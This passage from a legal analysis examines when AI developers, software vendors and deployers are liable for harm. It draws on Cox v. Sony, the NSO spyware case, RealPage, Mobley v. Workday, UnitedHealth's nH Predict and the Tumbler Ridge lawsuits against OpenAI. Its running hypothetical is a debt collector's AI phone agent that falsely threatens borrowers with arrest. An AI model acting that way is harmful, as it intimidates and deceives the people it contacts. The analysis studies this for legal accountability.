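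The lender's borrowers are in a similar position, because two sales separate the developer from the lender. The developer's 3% test result suggests that some lender will end up with an agent that threatens people, which is roughly as much as the gun makers knew about their dealers.

### The billion-dollar verdict

*Cox v. Sony* (March 2026) went further, because the supplier had information about particular accounts. In 2013 and 2014, record companies sent the internet provider Cox over 163,000 notices identifying accounts that they said were sharing copyrighted music. Cox had a thirteen-step policy that began with polite requests. Over two years it cut off 32 subscribers for repeated infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A manager who handled such complaints had written "F the dmca!!!" in an email about the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which encourages providers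 to act against repeat infringers. The jury awarded about $1 billion, just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works.

The appeals court ordered a new trial on damages but agreed that Cox was liable for contributory infringement, which means helping someone else infringe. It relied on evidence that Cox had traced infringement to particular accounts, believed the infringement would continue, and kept the accounts open to preserve its revenue.

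The Supreme Court reversed unanimously. Writing for seven justices, Thomas held that a service provider is liable only if it intended customers to use the service to infringe, and that a plaintiff can show this intent only through inducement or tailoring. Inducement means actively encouraging infringement through specific acts, and tailoring means providing a service with no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Cox had sold ordinary internet access and discouraged piracy, though weakly, so neither applied, despite the evidence about revenue and known accounts.

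Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had closed off other common-law claims without good reason. She would have kept aiding-and-abetting liability, under which a court can sometimes infer that a defendant intended to help from its near-certainty about what would follow. But she thought Cox knew too little to support that inference. After three notices about a family home, Cox could be nearly certain that someone would use the connection to infringe again, but could not tell whether it would be a particular member of the household or a neighbor with the Wi-Fi password. Cox also served universities, hospitals and smaller internet providers with thousands of users.

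A company that sells access to an AI model often knows much more about its customers. It has a business customer's account details, contract and stated use, and it may also have the conversations, unless it has promised not to store them. Sotomayor's reasoning could therefore apply to a developer that keeps serving a customer after reading about fraud in the customer's transcripts. That knowledge would not be enough for liability under the majority's rule, which governs copyright claims.

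Ochoa criticizes the majority for relying on the Betamax case without considering how a service differs from a product. Sony could do nothing about a video recorder after selling it, but an internet provider deals with its subscribers every month and can stop serving them. Hosted AI models differ from downloadable ones in the same way. In *Getting Online Copyright Right*, the law professors Cotropia and Gibson (2026) complain that the majority also distorted the ordinary meaning of intent, although they warn critics not to lose sight of the larger picture. Under the wider definition that Sotomayor quoted, a person intends a result if they are substantially certain it will happen and go ahead anyway.

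Ten weeks later the Court took the same approach to patents. In *Hikma v. Amarin*, a generic drug company had left a patented use of the heart drug Vascepa off its label, and the patent owner argued that the company's other statements still encouraged doctors to prescribe the drug for that use. The Court unanimously rejected the claim. The law firm Akin's *SCOTUS Unanimously Holds that Affirmative, Purposeful Conduct is Required* (2026) explains that the company must have taken steps designed to cause the patented use, and that steps that merely could cause it are not enough. Another firm, Mayer Brown, expects the ruling to affect copyright claims as well in *Supreme Court Holds That To State A Claim For Inducing Patent Infringement* (2026).

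### What lower courts have done with *Cox*

Soon after *Cox*, *The New York Times* dropped its contributory claim against OpenAI and the music publisher Concord dropped its secondary claims against Anthropic, according to *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026), on the AI copyright blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World. The newspaper instead proposed a claim that Microsoft had built a computing platform exclusively for OpenAI and designed it to train OpenAI's models. That looks like an attempt to plead that the platform was tailored to infringement, but training a model is not necessarily infringement, so the platform may well have a lawful use even with a single customer. Film studios suing the image generator Midjourney are trying the other theory, arguing that *Cox* still lets them claim that Midjourney intentionally promoted infringement, according to Law360's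 *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

A claim against the chipmaker Nvidia survived a motion to dismiss in May 2026. Writers allege that Nvidia's toolkit for building language models included scripts, or small programs, that downloaded and prepared a dataset containing pirated books. Nvidia argued that the toolkit has many lawful uses, but the judge considered only the scripts, which the writers say had no purpose except to speed up infringement. *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026), a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, explains that he also held that a company can induce infringement without advertising it. The writers have not yet had to prove their allegations.

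The judge's choice to look at the scripts limits the Betamax defense. Every large AI model has lawful uses, so if courts always considered the whole model, no plaintiff could prove tailoring. A plaintiff has a better chance challenging a particular feature, template or specially trained version.

The other early decision is harder to reconcile with *Cox*. The photographer Michael Grecco's company says Twitter ignored more than 100 notices it sent about specific images. Six days after *Cox*, a federal judge in California let the claim continue, noting that Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) concludes that *Cox* does not protect willful blindness to specific infringement. That may be too hopeful for plaintiffs, because the Supreme Court treated Cox's warnings as evidence against inducement but did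 not hold that sending none would amount to inducement. Even willful blindness establishes only knowledge, as in *Global-Tech*.

### Suppliers that shaped their product to the wrong

A U.S. Senate investigation published in 2017 found that the classified-ads site Backpage had used software to delete words such as "lolita" and "teenage" from ads for sex before publishing them. Staff had chosen the words, though the software deleted them from ads that nobody had read. The site's chief executive, Carl Ferrer, pleaded guilty in 2018 to conspiring to facilitate prostitution, and in 2023 a jury convicted two other executives of the same conspiracy. It convicted the co-founder Michael Lacey of a single money-laundering count and could not agree on most of the 86 charges against him. Jurors may struggle to decide what one owner intended even when there is strong evidence of what the company did.

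FedEx carried parcels for illegal pharmacies on the same terms as for everyone else. When prosecutors abandoned their case in 2016, Judge Charles Breyer called the company "factually innocent". He noted that FedEx had repeatedly asked drug enforcement officials which customers it should stop serving, and they had been unwilling or unable to name them. A general warning about online pharmacies is much weaker evidence of a supplier's knowledge than the name of a specific customer. Backpage's own edits showed that it knew what the ads were for.

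The Israeli company NSO Group, which sells governments a program called Pegasus that takes over phones, also blamed its customers and lost. In 2019 WhatsApp sued NSO for using WhatsApp's servers to put Pegasus on about 1,400 devices. NSO argued that its government customers operated the program and chose the targets, and that it should share those governments' immunity from lawsuits. The Ninth Circuit rejected the immunity argument in 2021. In December 2024, Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled that NSO had violated federal and California computer-crime laws and broken WhatsApp's terms of service. NSO's engineers had taken apart WhatsApp's software and built a modified version that delivered the spyware. Evidence in the case indicated that customers did little more than enter a phone number, and NSO's system did the rest.

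In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation from NSO and about $167 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant. In October Judge Hamilton cut the punitive damages to about $4 million, nine times the compensation, and ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp.

WhatsApp did not need to show that NSO had helped a government commit a wrong, because NSO itself had broken into WhatsApp's system, using its own method on targets its customers chose. An AI company that sold an agent to break into whatever account the customer named would be in NSO's position, particularly if the agent ran on the company's own servers. The developer of a general coding model that a criminal directs at a bank is in a different position, because it did not build the intrusion.

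### How far the rulings reach

The decisions in favor of suppliers are all limited in scope. *Taamneh* interprets a terrorism statute, *Cox* concerns copyright and *Hikma* concerns patents. In the gun case, the Court applied federal criminal law because of the wording of a statute that protects gun makers. That statute does not give them blanket immunity, as Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* points out. None of these decisions binds a state court applying its own accident or fraud law.

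Many state courts follow section 876(b) of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's older summary of tort law. It makes a person liable for harm that another causes if he knows that the other's conduct is a breach of duty and gives "substantial assistance or encouragement". He does not have to want the harm. In *Casey v. U.S. Bank* (2005), a California appeals court stated that ordinary banking services can count as substantial assistance if the bank actually knew that it was helping a customer commit a specific wrong. The plaintiff lost because the complaint did not adequately allege such knowledge. The rule is still wider than the one in *Cox*.

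*Halberstam v. Welch* (1983) shows how much a court may infer under the restatement. Bernard Welch, a burglar, killed a doctor who surprised him during a break-in. Linda Hamilton, who lived with Welch, kept his accounts and typed letters to people who bought his stolen goods. She was not there that night, and the court did not find that she had planned a killing, but it held her liable to the doctor's family because she had knowingly given regular help to a criminal business in which violence was foreseeable. Congress named *Halberstam* as the model for the terrorism statute, so the justices in *Taamneh* had to reconcile the two cases. They weighed knowledge and assistance together, so that stronger evidence of one can make up for weaker evidence of the other. They also accepted that there may be "daylight between the rules" for crimes and civil wrongs, in a passage reproduced by the law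 firm Rieders Travis.

State law is not always friendlier to victims. The Texas Supreme Court has said it has never decided whether Texas recognizes a civil claim for aiding and abetting. Judges in other states may adopt the reasoning of *Taamneh* because they find it sensible, though it does not bind them. The contrast is clearer in trademark law, where the Supreme Court's 1982 *Inwood* decision makes a manufacturer liable if it keeps supplying someone it "knows or has reason to know" is infringing a trademark. Ochoa expects defendants to use *Cox* to attack that rule.

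Some federal claims fail before a court considers the supplier's conduct. Members of the Falun Gong spiritual movement alleged that Cisco developed customized surveillance software, called Golden Shield, that Chinese authorities used to find and torture them. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Puts Curbs on Human-Rights Suits in Cisco Win* reports that Cisco denies customizing products for repression. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held that neither human-rights statute in the case allows lawsuits for aiding and abetting, according to the law firm White & Case's alert *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability* (2026). The justices therefore did not have to decide whether selling customized software to a torturer would be enough for liability.

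### Four ways of selling an AI system

A developer that sells the same model to everyone on the same terms is very unlikely to be liable for helping a customer do wrong. It knows that some customers will commit fraud, but that kind of knowledge was not enough in *Taamneh* or the gun case. It would usually not be enough under section 876 either, because the developer does not know whose conduct it is assisting. The test report in the phone-agent case would not change that.

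The developer's well-informed critics would reply that a chatbot does more than sugar or a search ranking can. A fraudster who asks a model for help gets a script written for his particular victim. But the developer treated him like its other customers, and a court would have to decide whether the model's help counts as the developer's. Plaintiffs who accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting its users' wrongs face that question. The Supreme Court's recent cases don't resolve it, since none of the suppliers in them sold anything that could answer a customer's questions. In *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*, a commentary on *Cox*, Mann expects the decision to feature in disputes over AI systems that go astray without anyone intending it.

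The developer's position gets much worse if its staff adapt the model for one abusive customer. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on selected examples, so that its output becomes more like them. Suppose the developer's engineers fine-tune a model on the lender's most successful calls, read some of the transcripts and find arrest threats in them. If they carry on, the developer is knowingly giving the lender special help with illegal debt collection, much as Direct Sales knowingly helped Tate. The deciding fact is what the engineers knew about the examples. If the lender had uploaded its own recordings through an automated service open to any customer, the developer's role would look more like Twitter's.

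The borrowers would still find it difficult to prove tailoring in the *Cox* sense, because a model trained to collect debts can also make lawful calls. They would do better to argue inducement or, outside copyright, aiding and abetting.

A plaintiff's case is easiest when the seller advertised the tool for wrongdoing. In 2023 a seller on a hacking forum offered WormGPT, a chatbot promoted as free of ethical limits and useful for writing fraudulent business emails. The program's harmless uses would not protect such a seller, because *Grokster* allows a court to use a company's own words as evidence of its purpose. A victim would still have to show that somebody used the tool against him, which may be hard when criminals hide their identities. If a reseller wrote the advertisement, the developer's liability would depend on whether its staff had seen and approved it.

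Outcomes are least predictable when a supplier keeps selling after a specific warning. Suppose a borrower's lawyer sends the software firm a recording of the agent threatening arrest, with the lender's name and the date of the call, and the firm keeps hosting the agent. The firm knows the customer, the conduct and at least one victim, which is more than the gun makers or FedEx were shown to know. A federal prosecutor would probably still fail without evidence that the firm wanted the threats to work. In California, the borrowers would have a good argument that the firm had actual knowledge of a specific wrong and substantially assisted it by running the software. In Texas, they might have no claim for assisting the wrong, whatever the firm knew.

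The firm's response to the warning could settle whether it is liable. Its lawyers would stress any effort to stop the threats, however small, since even polite requests helped Cox. But if an account manager answered the warning by offering the lender a discount to renew its contract, the borrowers or a prosecutor could compare the firm with Direct Sales. A warning that such agents sometimes threaten people, without naming the lender, would be much weaker evidence for the borrowers.

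## When a deployer acts through a vendor's algorithm

NSO Group blamed its customers for what its spyware did. A customer can also blame its supplier. The lender, for example, could say that it bought the phone agent in good faith and that the agent chose to make the threats. Landlords, employers and a health insurer have faced lawsuits over software that recommends rents, ranks job applicants or predicts how long a patient will need care. Plaintiffs in all three fields can sometimes win without proving that anyone intended the harm.

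### Rivals with the same pricing adviser

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits competitors from agreeing on prices. A seller may watch its rivals and match their prices, so a plaintiff has to prove some kind of agreement. That is difficult when the rivals never spoke to each other but bought the same software.

Suppose two landlords each own 100 similar apartments. If both charge $1,000 a month, each rents out 90 and takes in $90,000. If both charged $1,100, each would rent out 85 and take in $93,500. But a landlord who raised the rent alone would rent out only 70, for $77,000, while the cheaper one filled all 100 and took in $100,000. So neither wants to raise the rent first, and each would be tempted to undercut the other once both had. Members of a traditional cartel deal with this by making promises and spying on each other. A vendor that receives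 both landlords' figures can recommend $1,100 to each, and each can accept because it expects the other to get the same advice. The vendor can also see at once if either landlord starts undercutting the other.

The U.S. Supreme Court considered a similar arrangement, made by letter, in *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). The manager of two Texas theater chains wrote to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients. He demanded that when their best films later moved to cheaper theaters, the distributors require those theaters to charge at least 25 cents and not show the films in double bills. No one proved that the distributors had discussed the letter, but they imposed the restrictions in several cities. The Court upheld a finding of conspiracy because each distributor knew that the others had received the same demand, and each stood to lose business if it complied alone.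 The Court also drew an unfavorable inference from the distributors' failure to call as witnesses the executives who could have explained their decisions.

American antitrust agencies have argued that the same reasoning covers software. Arnold & Porter (2025) summarizes their view that a proposal for collective action can become an illegal agreement when competitors accept it by signing up with a common software provider, even if they never deal with each other directly. Unlike the theater manager's letter, though, a software license usually doesn't make it obvious that the vendor wants joint action.

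In *Eturas* (2016), the EU's highest court had to decide what users knew about a shared system. Lithuanian travel agencies sold trips through the same online booking platform. In 2009 its administrator messaged them through the platform's internal mail to announce a 3% cap on online discounts, then changed the software to apply it. Agencies could still offer bigger discounts, but only by taking extra technical steps. The Lithuanian competition authority fined the platform's owner and 30 agencies, some of which said they had never read the message.

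The court held that sending the message did not by itself prove that the agencies knew its contents. A national court could presume that they knew if other consistent evidence supported this and each agency had a fair chance to prove otherwise. An agency could do so, for example, by showing that it had not opened the message. An agency that did know was presumed to have joined the scheme unless it had objected, reported the scheme to the authorities or regularly given larger discounts. The EU court left the Lithuanian court to apply these rules to each agency.

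Hotel guests in Las Vegas tried a different argument against Caesars, Wynn and other hotel companies that licensed GuestRev, a program that recommended room prices at least once a day. A hotel could set the program to apply its prices automatically, and the vendor, Cendyn, advertised that hotels accepted 90% of its recommendations. But the hotels had adopted the software one by one from 2004 to about 2014, which looks little like eight distributors responding to the same letter. On appeal, the guests dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed with each other. They argued that the licenses, followed by higher prices, were enough for a court to examine whether competition had suffered.

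Judge Bea (2025) rejected that argument for the Ninth Circuit in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*. He compared Cendyn to a research firm that tells several hotels that gamblers like to sleep late. Each hotel may then charge for a late check-out, but it still wants to take guests from the others. The American Antitrust Institute (2025), an advocacy group, urged the full court to rehear the case, but the court refused in December 2025, according to Law360's *Gibson, et al. v. Cendyn Group, LLC, et al*. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on April 20, 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026).

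Bea's comparison works if the software maximizes each hotel's profit separately, but it works badly for the two landlords, because the advice to charge $1,100 is only worth following if the rival gets it too. Bea did not rule out liability in a case like theirs. He noted that the guests had not accused Cendyn of using one hotel's confidential data in another's recommendations, and that the analysis might change if it had shared such data. He also said that hotels could be liable for agreeing to follow the recommendations even if the recommendations were optional. He did not decide whether a company restrains trade when it gives a vendor binding control over its prices.

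RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends apartment rents, did share data, according to the government's 2024 complaint. Common Dreams quotes the complaint's allegation that competing landlords agreed to give RealPage "nonpublic, competitively sensitive information" to train and run its algorithm. Tenants had already brought a class action in Tennessee. In December 2023 Judge Waverly Crenshaw let much of it proceed, reasoning that each landlord had given RealPage its private data knowing that RealPage would require the same of its competitors and use the data to advise them all. That knowledge put a landlord in much the same position as the distributor who could see that the letter was also addressed to seven others.

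RealPage and the Justice Department announced a settlement in November 2025, subject to a judge's approval. Newsday reported that RealPage would pay no damages and admit no wrongdoing. According to Baker McKenzie (2025), RealPage's models may train only on lease data at least 12 months old and may not analyze areas smaller than a state. RealPage must also change features that limited rent cuts or aligned competitors' prices. Critics quoted by Common Dreams objected that landlords can also use public data to fix prices.

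According to the Justice Department, RealPage also has to cooperate in the government's case against property managers that used its software. That may matter more than the limits on data, because a pricing vendor may be able to say what its customers wanted and understood, just as Coscia's programmer could testify about what Coscia had asked for. The settlement did not end the lawsuits by state attorneys general or the Tennessee class action, according to CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent Software*.

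Software may also raise prices without any shared data or vendor. Economists led by Emilio Calvano found in 2020 that simple learning algorithms, competing in a simulated market, settled on prices above the competitive level without communicating. If rival sellers each bought such a program independently, they would have no agreement with each other, so section 1 would probably not apply. California and New York have since passed statutes on pricing algorithms, but these laws mostly concern tools that competitors share.

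### The vendor as the employer's agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruiting software and, he says, got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it only sold software and that the federal discrimination statutes cover employers and employment agencies.

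In *Mobley v. Workday* (July 2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let most of the case proceed. The anti-discrimination statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of one, and she held that a vendor can be an agent if an employer gives it a task that employers traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. A spreadsheet that an employer uses to filter out everyone over 40 does not make its vendor an agent, because the employer sets the rule and the spreadsheet only applies it. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools, by contrast, helped choose whom to reject.

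At the hearing, Lin gave Workday's lawyer a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers who use it don't know. The lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. On Workday's reading, the vendor wouldn't be liable either, because it wasn't the employer. Lin thought Congress had included agents in the statutes to close this gap. Under her reading, a vendor can be liable for its own intentional discrimination, but this doesn't help against a vendor that also doesn't know about the screening.

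Lin dismissed part of Mobley's case because he could not show that Workday intended to discriminate. He had argued that Workday was aware of its tools' effects, but under Ninth Circuit precedent, awareness of a policy's adverse consequences is not enough. The Supreme Court likewise held in 1979 that a decision maker must have chosen a policy "because of" its effect on a group, not merely "in spite of" it. In *Model Penal Code* terms, discrimination law requires something close to purpose here, so even proof that Workday had read a report on the disparity might not have been enough.

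His other main claim, disparate impact, does not require intent. A plaintiff must show that a particular practice causes a significant disparity for a protected group. Suppose a tool rates 500 of 1,000 white applicants as strong matches but only 300 of 1,000 equally qualified Black applicants, so Black applicants get that rating 60% as often. Since 1978, federal enforcement guidelines have generally treated a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact. The employer can still win a race claim by proving that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business, unless the applicant identifies an equally good alternative with a smaller disparity. An age claim is easier to defend, because the employer only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

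Lin allowed this claim to continue after comparing Mobley's rejections by many employers to a hundred qualified people like him all failing to get a job at one company. Few applicants could present similar evidence, and someone with only three rejections could not.

In May 2025 Judge Lin allowed Mobley to invite other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. Workday argued that its system cannot reject anyone without some action by an employer. Lin answered in *Mobley v. Workday* (2025) that a tool can take part in a decision without making the final rejection. In June 2026 she also ruled that California's discrimination law could apply to applicants elsewhere, because Workday allegedly ran the screening from its California headquarters. According to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026), she also kept alive a claim that the software treats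 gaps in employment as a sign of disability. Workday denies that its tools consider protected traits.

### Evidence that an effects test still needs

More than 15,000 people had joined the age claim by November 10, 2026, when Workday asked Lin to break up the group and to refuse wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. She has scheduled a hearing for March 9, 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the filings, in which Workday says that recruiters at each employer, not Workday, made the hiring decisions. Workday also says that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI features scored them, and that the applicants' expert did not analyze age because the data Workday and others produced did not include it.

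A plaintiff who does not have to prove intent still needs records. An employer that never records applicants' ages may be trying to avoid discrimination, but without ages nobody can easily measure whether older applicants do worse. Someone could estimate ages from graduation dates, though less reliably. Workday also says that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. If that is right, it is a serious problem for the claim, because the feature cannot have caused rejections by employers that did not use it. But applicants' accounts of rejection are a crude measure, and comparing rejection rates at the two groups of employers would be much more informative.

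The federal government has meanwhile stopped supporting such claims. On April 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281. It directed the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination law, to stop using disparate impact, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The commission had backed Mobley in 2024. But according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), it had never brought an AI case of its own, so the order mainly removed the possibility that it would.

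The order does not change the statutes, and the law firm Fisher Phillips points out that private lawsuits can continue. But the commission can demand a company's records during an investigation, while a private applicant usually gets them only after a judge has found the complaint plausible. Because the commission looks only for intentional discrimination, an employer that buys a scoring tool and never asks how it treats older applicants faces little risk from federal investigators, who would need evidence that someone chose the tool because of its effect on them.

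### An insurer and its own policy

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. He had a UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage plan, a private alternative to the government's ordinary coverage for older people. When the insurer stopped paying for his nursing-home care, his family spent roughly $150,000 over the following year, until he died. In 2023 his estate and others sued over nH Predict, software that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving the hospital. The vendor, naviHealth, was part of UnitedHealth's corporate group, so it was harder for the insurer than for most customers to claim that it didn't understand the product.

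The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth used the predictions to override patients' doctors and pressed employees to keep each stay within 1% of the predicted length. It also alleges that over 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, patients would appeal 20 of every 10,000 denials and win at least 18, leaving 9,980 unreviewed. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate among the other denials could be far lower. The reversals are therefore better evidence that UnitedHealth had reason to check its denials than that most of them were wrong. The company says that nH Predict helps staff plan care and does not make coverage decisions.

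In February 2025 John Tunheim, a federal judge in Minnesota, dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaces state law on how insurers decide coverage. He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty to perform a contract in good faith. UnitedHealth's policy documents said its clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. A court could compare that promise with what the company did without deciding whether Medicare should have covered the care.

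For the contract claim, the families have to prove that the software in effect replaced the promised human judgment. They do not need to prove that anyone at UnitedHealth wanted to deny necessary care or knew that the predictions were wrong. If a doctor's name is on every denial, the families will need to show how much the doctor did. Reporters found in 2023 that doctors at another insurer, Cigna, had signed off on denials in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Records of how doctors reviewed denials could matter more than evidence of how the algorithm works.

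The contract claim depends on wording that the company controls. An insurer could change its documents to say that staff may rely on software, and future patients would then lose the claim unless a statute or regulation requires a doctor's judgment.

### Which rule would reach the lender

Antitrust law would not help the borrowers, because the lender acted alone. The presumption from *Eturas* might help if an American court adopted it. Suppose the software firm had posted the developer's 3% result on the screen where the lender's managers checked repayments every morning. A court could presume the managers had seen it unless they proved otherwise. The presumption would not help with the 40 unread complaints, since the lender can show that nobody opened them. A travel agency in *Eturas* could rebut the presumption in the same way, so the rule shifts the burden of proof but still favors companies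 that don't read what they receive.

An effects test would cover the lender only if the threats fell more heavily on a protected group. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lending discrimination against people whose income comes from public assistance, and federal rules count unemployment benefits as public assistance. If the agent threatened only borrowers who said they had lost their jobs, people on those benefits would be heavily overrepresented among its victims. The borrowers would not have to prove that anyone at the lender had noticed this, but they would need to know who had been threatened, and the lender kept no transcripts. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act allows claims based on effects alone, and federal agencies have turned against such claims.

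A contract claim depends on the wording of the loan agreement. If it said that trained staff would contact borrowers who fell behind, those borrowers could argue, as Lokken's family did, that they did not get what the lender had promised, but most loan agreements say little about who will call. Even a successful claim might bring little money, because courts rarely award damages for distress in a contract case.

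Lin's reasoning about agents has a closer counterpart in debt-collection law. The federal Fair Debt Collection Practices Act prohibits false threats of arrest, and a borrower generally does not have to prove that the collector meant to make them. The Act applies mainly to companies that collect debts for others, so it usually would not cover a lender collecting its own loans under its own name, but it might cover the software firm. The firm could argue that, like the spreadsheet vendor, it only supplies a tool, but its agent phones borrowers, decides what to say and asks for the money. No court has to follow an employment ruling on that point, though the comparison is a good one. California's debt-collection statute also covers lenders, so borrowers there could sue the lender directly.

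A collector has a defense under the federal Act if it proves that the violation was unintentional and happened despite procedures reasonably designed to prevent it. A software firm that never tested the agent with an aggressive goal, and a customer that threw away the call records, would have very little evidence for this defense.

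## Lawsuits over what AI developers knew

Nobody at the lender had read the complaints, so its borrowers would struggle to prove that anyone there knew about the threats. The families suing OpenAI over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, have stronger evidence of what the company knew. OpenAI acknowledges that it banned the shooter's account over concerning conversations with ChatGPT eight months before the attack. The dispute is about what else it should have done.

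When staff have read a warning, the legal question is whether the company had a duty to protect strangers. When nobody has read the conversation, the plaintiff has to argue that the company should have looked, because the harm was foreseeable or sometimes because the company was willfully blind. Other plaintiffs try to avoid the question of knowledge by bringing product liability claims over a feature the developer built. The number of suits is growing quickly. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that 30 suits from Tumbler Ridge were filed in one day, adding to more than 30 earlier cases against AI companies over harm involving chatbot users.

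### The account that OpenAI closed

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. The B.C. government (2026) counts 27 people wounded.

According to one complaint, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning". OpenAI closed the account without telling the police. She opened another, which the company says it learned about only after the shooting. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologized to the town for not alerting the police to the first account.

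Seven families sued in federal court in San Francisco in April, and 30 people who had been at the school, including students and teachers, followed on September 2. Both groups allege that OpenAI's investigators read the flagged conversations, concluded that they "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that leaders overruled them. The September plaintiffs also allege that the decision came from the global affairs team, which handles public relations, and that Altman ratified it.

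Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that the head of global affairs took part, and denied that public relations influenced such decisions. But he mentioned "our original referral decision", so someone at OpenAI evidently considered calling the police. His statement does not establish what the investigators recommended.

The plaintiffs make their allegation about who made the decision "on information and belief", the phrase lawyers use when they think something is true but cannot yet prove it. They have a practical reason to allege that senior leaders were involved. Under California law, a corporation owes punitive damages for an employee's conduct only if an officer, director or managing agent authorized or ratified it, knew in advance that the employee was unfit, or was personally guilty of malice, fraud or oppression. OpenAI might have to pay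 compensation for an investigator's mistake, but it could owe far more, in punitive damages, if Altman ratified the decision.

British Columbia sued in the same court in September, alleging negligence. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) quotes the province's claim that "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". The province would also have to prove that claim, with evidence of what the police would have done with the information and whether that would have stopped an attack eight months later.

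The victims also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooting, which is harder to prove. They must show that the company knew of the wrong and assisted it, and OpenAI says it never did both at the same time. In June 2025 its staff knew about the conversations, but closing the account ended the assistance. ChatGPT answered the shooter again once she had a second account, but the company says nobody there knew who she was. Failing to call the police would count as assistance only if OpenAI had a duty to call them.

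The April complaints argue that OpenAI should also have acted on the second account (Michigan Public, 2026). To prove knowledge, the plaintiffs would need something like willful blindness. They would have a good argument if an employee thought it highly probable that the banned user would return and someone decided not to check. If OpenAI merely had a sign-up system that banned users could easily get around, it may have been negligent, but that would not amount to knowledge.

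### Two disputes before the merits

In motions to dismiss filed in September, OpenAI argues that the cases belong in British Columbia, where it says the witnesses and records are. It also says the shooting involves the province's "local law enforcement, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation, and schools" (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). This list suggests whom OpenAI might blame at trial. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, replies that OpenAI decided in the United States not to report.

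Where the case is heard could matter as much as the law. Since 1978, Canada's Supreme Court has capped damages for pain and suffering at an amount now worth less than C$500,000, and Canadian punitive awards are usually small by American standards. Moving the case to Canada would not necessarily free OpenAI from the question of whether it had a duty to act. In *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006), the Canadian court held that party hosts owed no duty of care to a person whom a drunk guest injured on the road. But it noted that such a duty can arise when a defendant invites people to an obvious risk that it created or controls, or runs a business that carries responsibilities to the public.

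The other dispute was over the chat logs, which OpenAI and Altman wanted kept secret. They cited provincial privacy law, the police investigation and the federal Stored Communications Act, which restricts disclosure of users' electronic communications. On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to seal the logs, as CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports. She noted that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and that OpenAI had not shown that the federal statute applies to ChatGPT. She ordered the logs released on December 8, except for conversations about making weapons and explosives.

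One passage in the ruling may help the plaintiffs, although the ruling does not decide liability. Corley described ChatGPT's responses to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems as "a central issue" in the cases. If that is right, the trial will cover both what ChatGPT told her and what the staff did after reading it.

### The therapist's duty to protect

The argument that a company should have called the police relies on a rule for psychotherapists. In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told his psychologist at the university hospital that he was going to kill a young woman when she came back from Brazil. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They questioned him, thought he was rational and let him go. The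 psychologist's superior then ordered the staff to take no further action and to destroy the letter to the police and the therapy notes. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her that October.

The law does not ordinarily require anyone to protect a stranger from another person's violence. *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) relied on an exception for defendants who have a special relationship with the attacker or the victim. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim if he determines that a patient is seriously dangerous to her, or should have determined it by the standards of his profession. This could mean warning her, telling the police or taking other steps. Justice Stanley Mosk accepted the claim because this psychologist had actually predicted violence, but he objected to the words "should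 have" because he doubted that psychiatrists could predict violence reliably.

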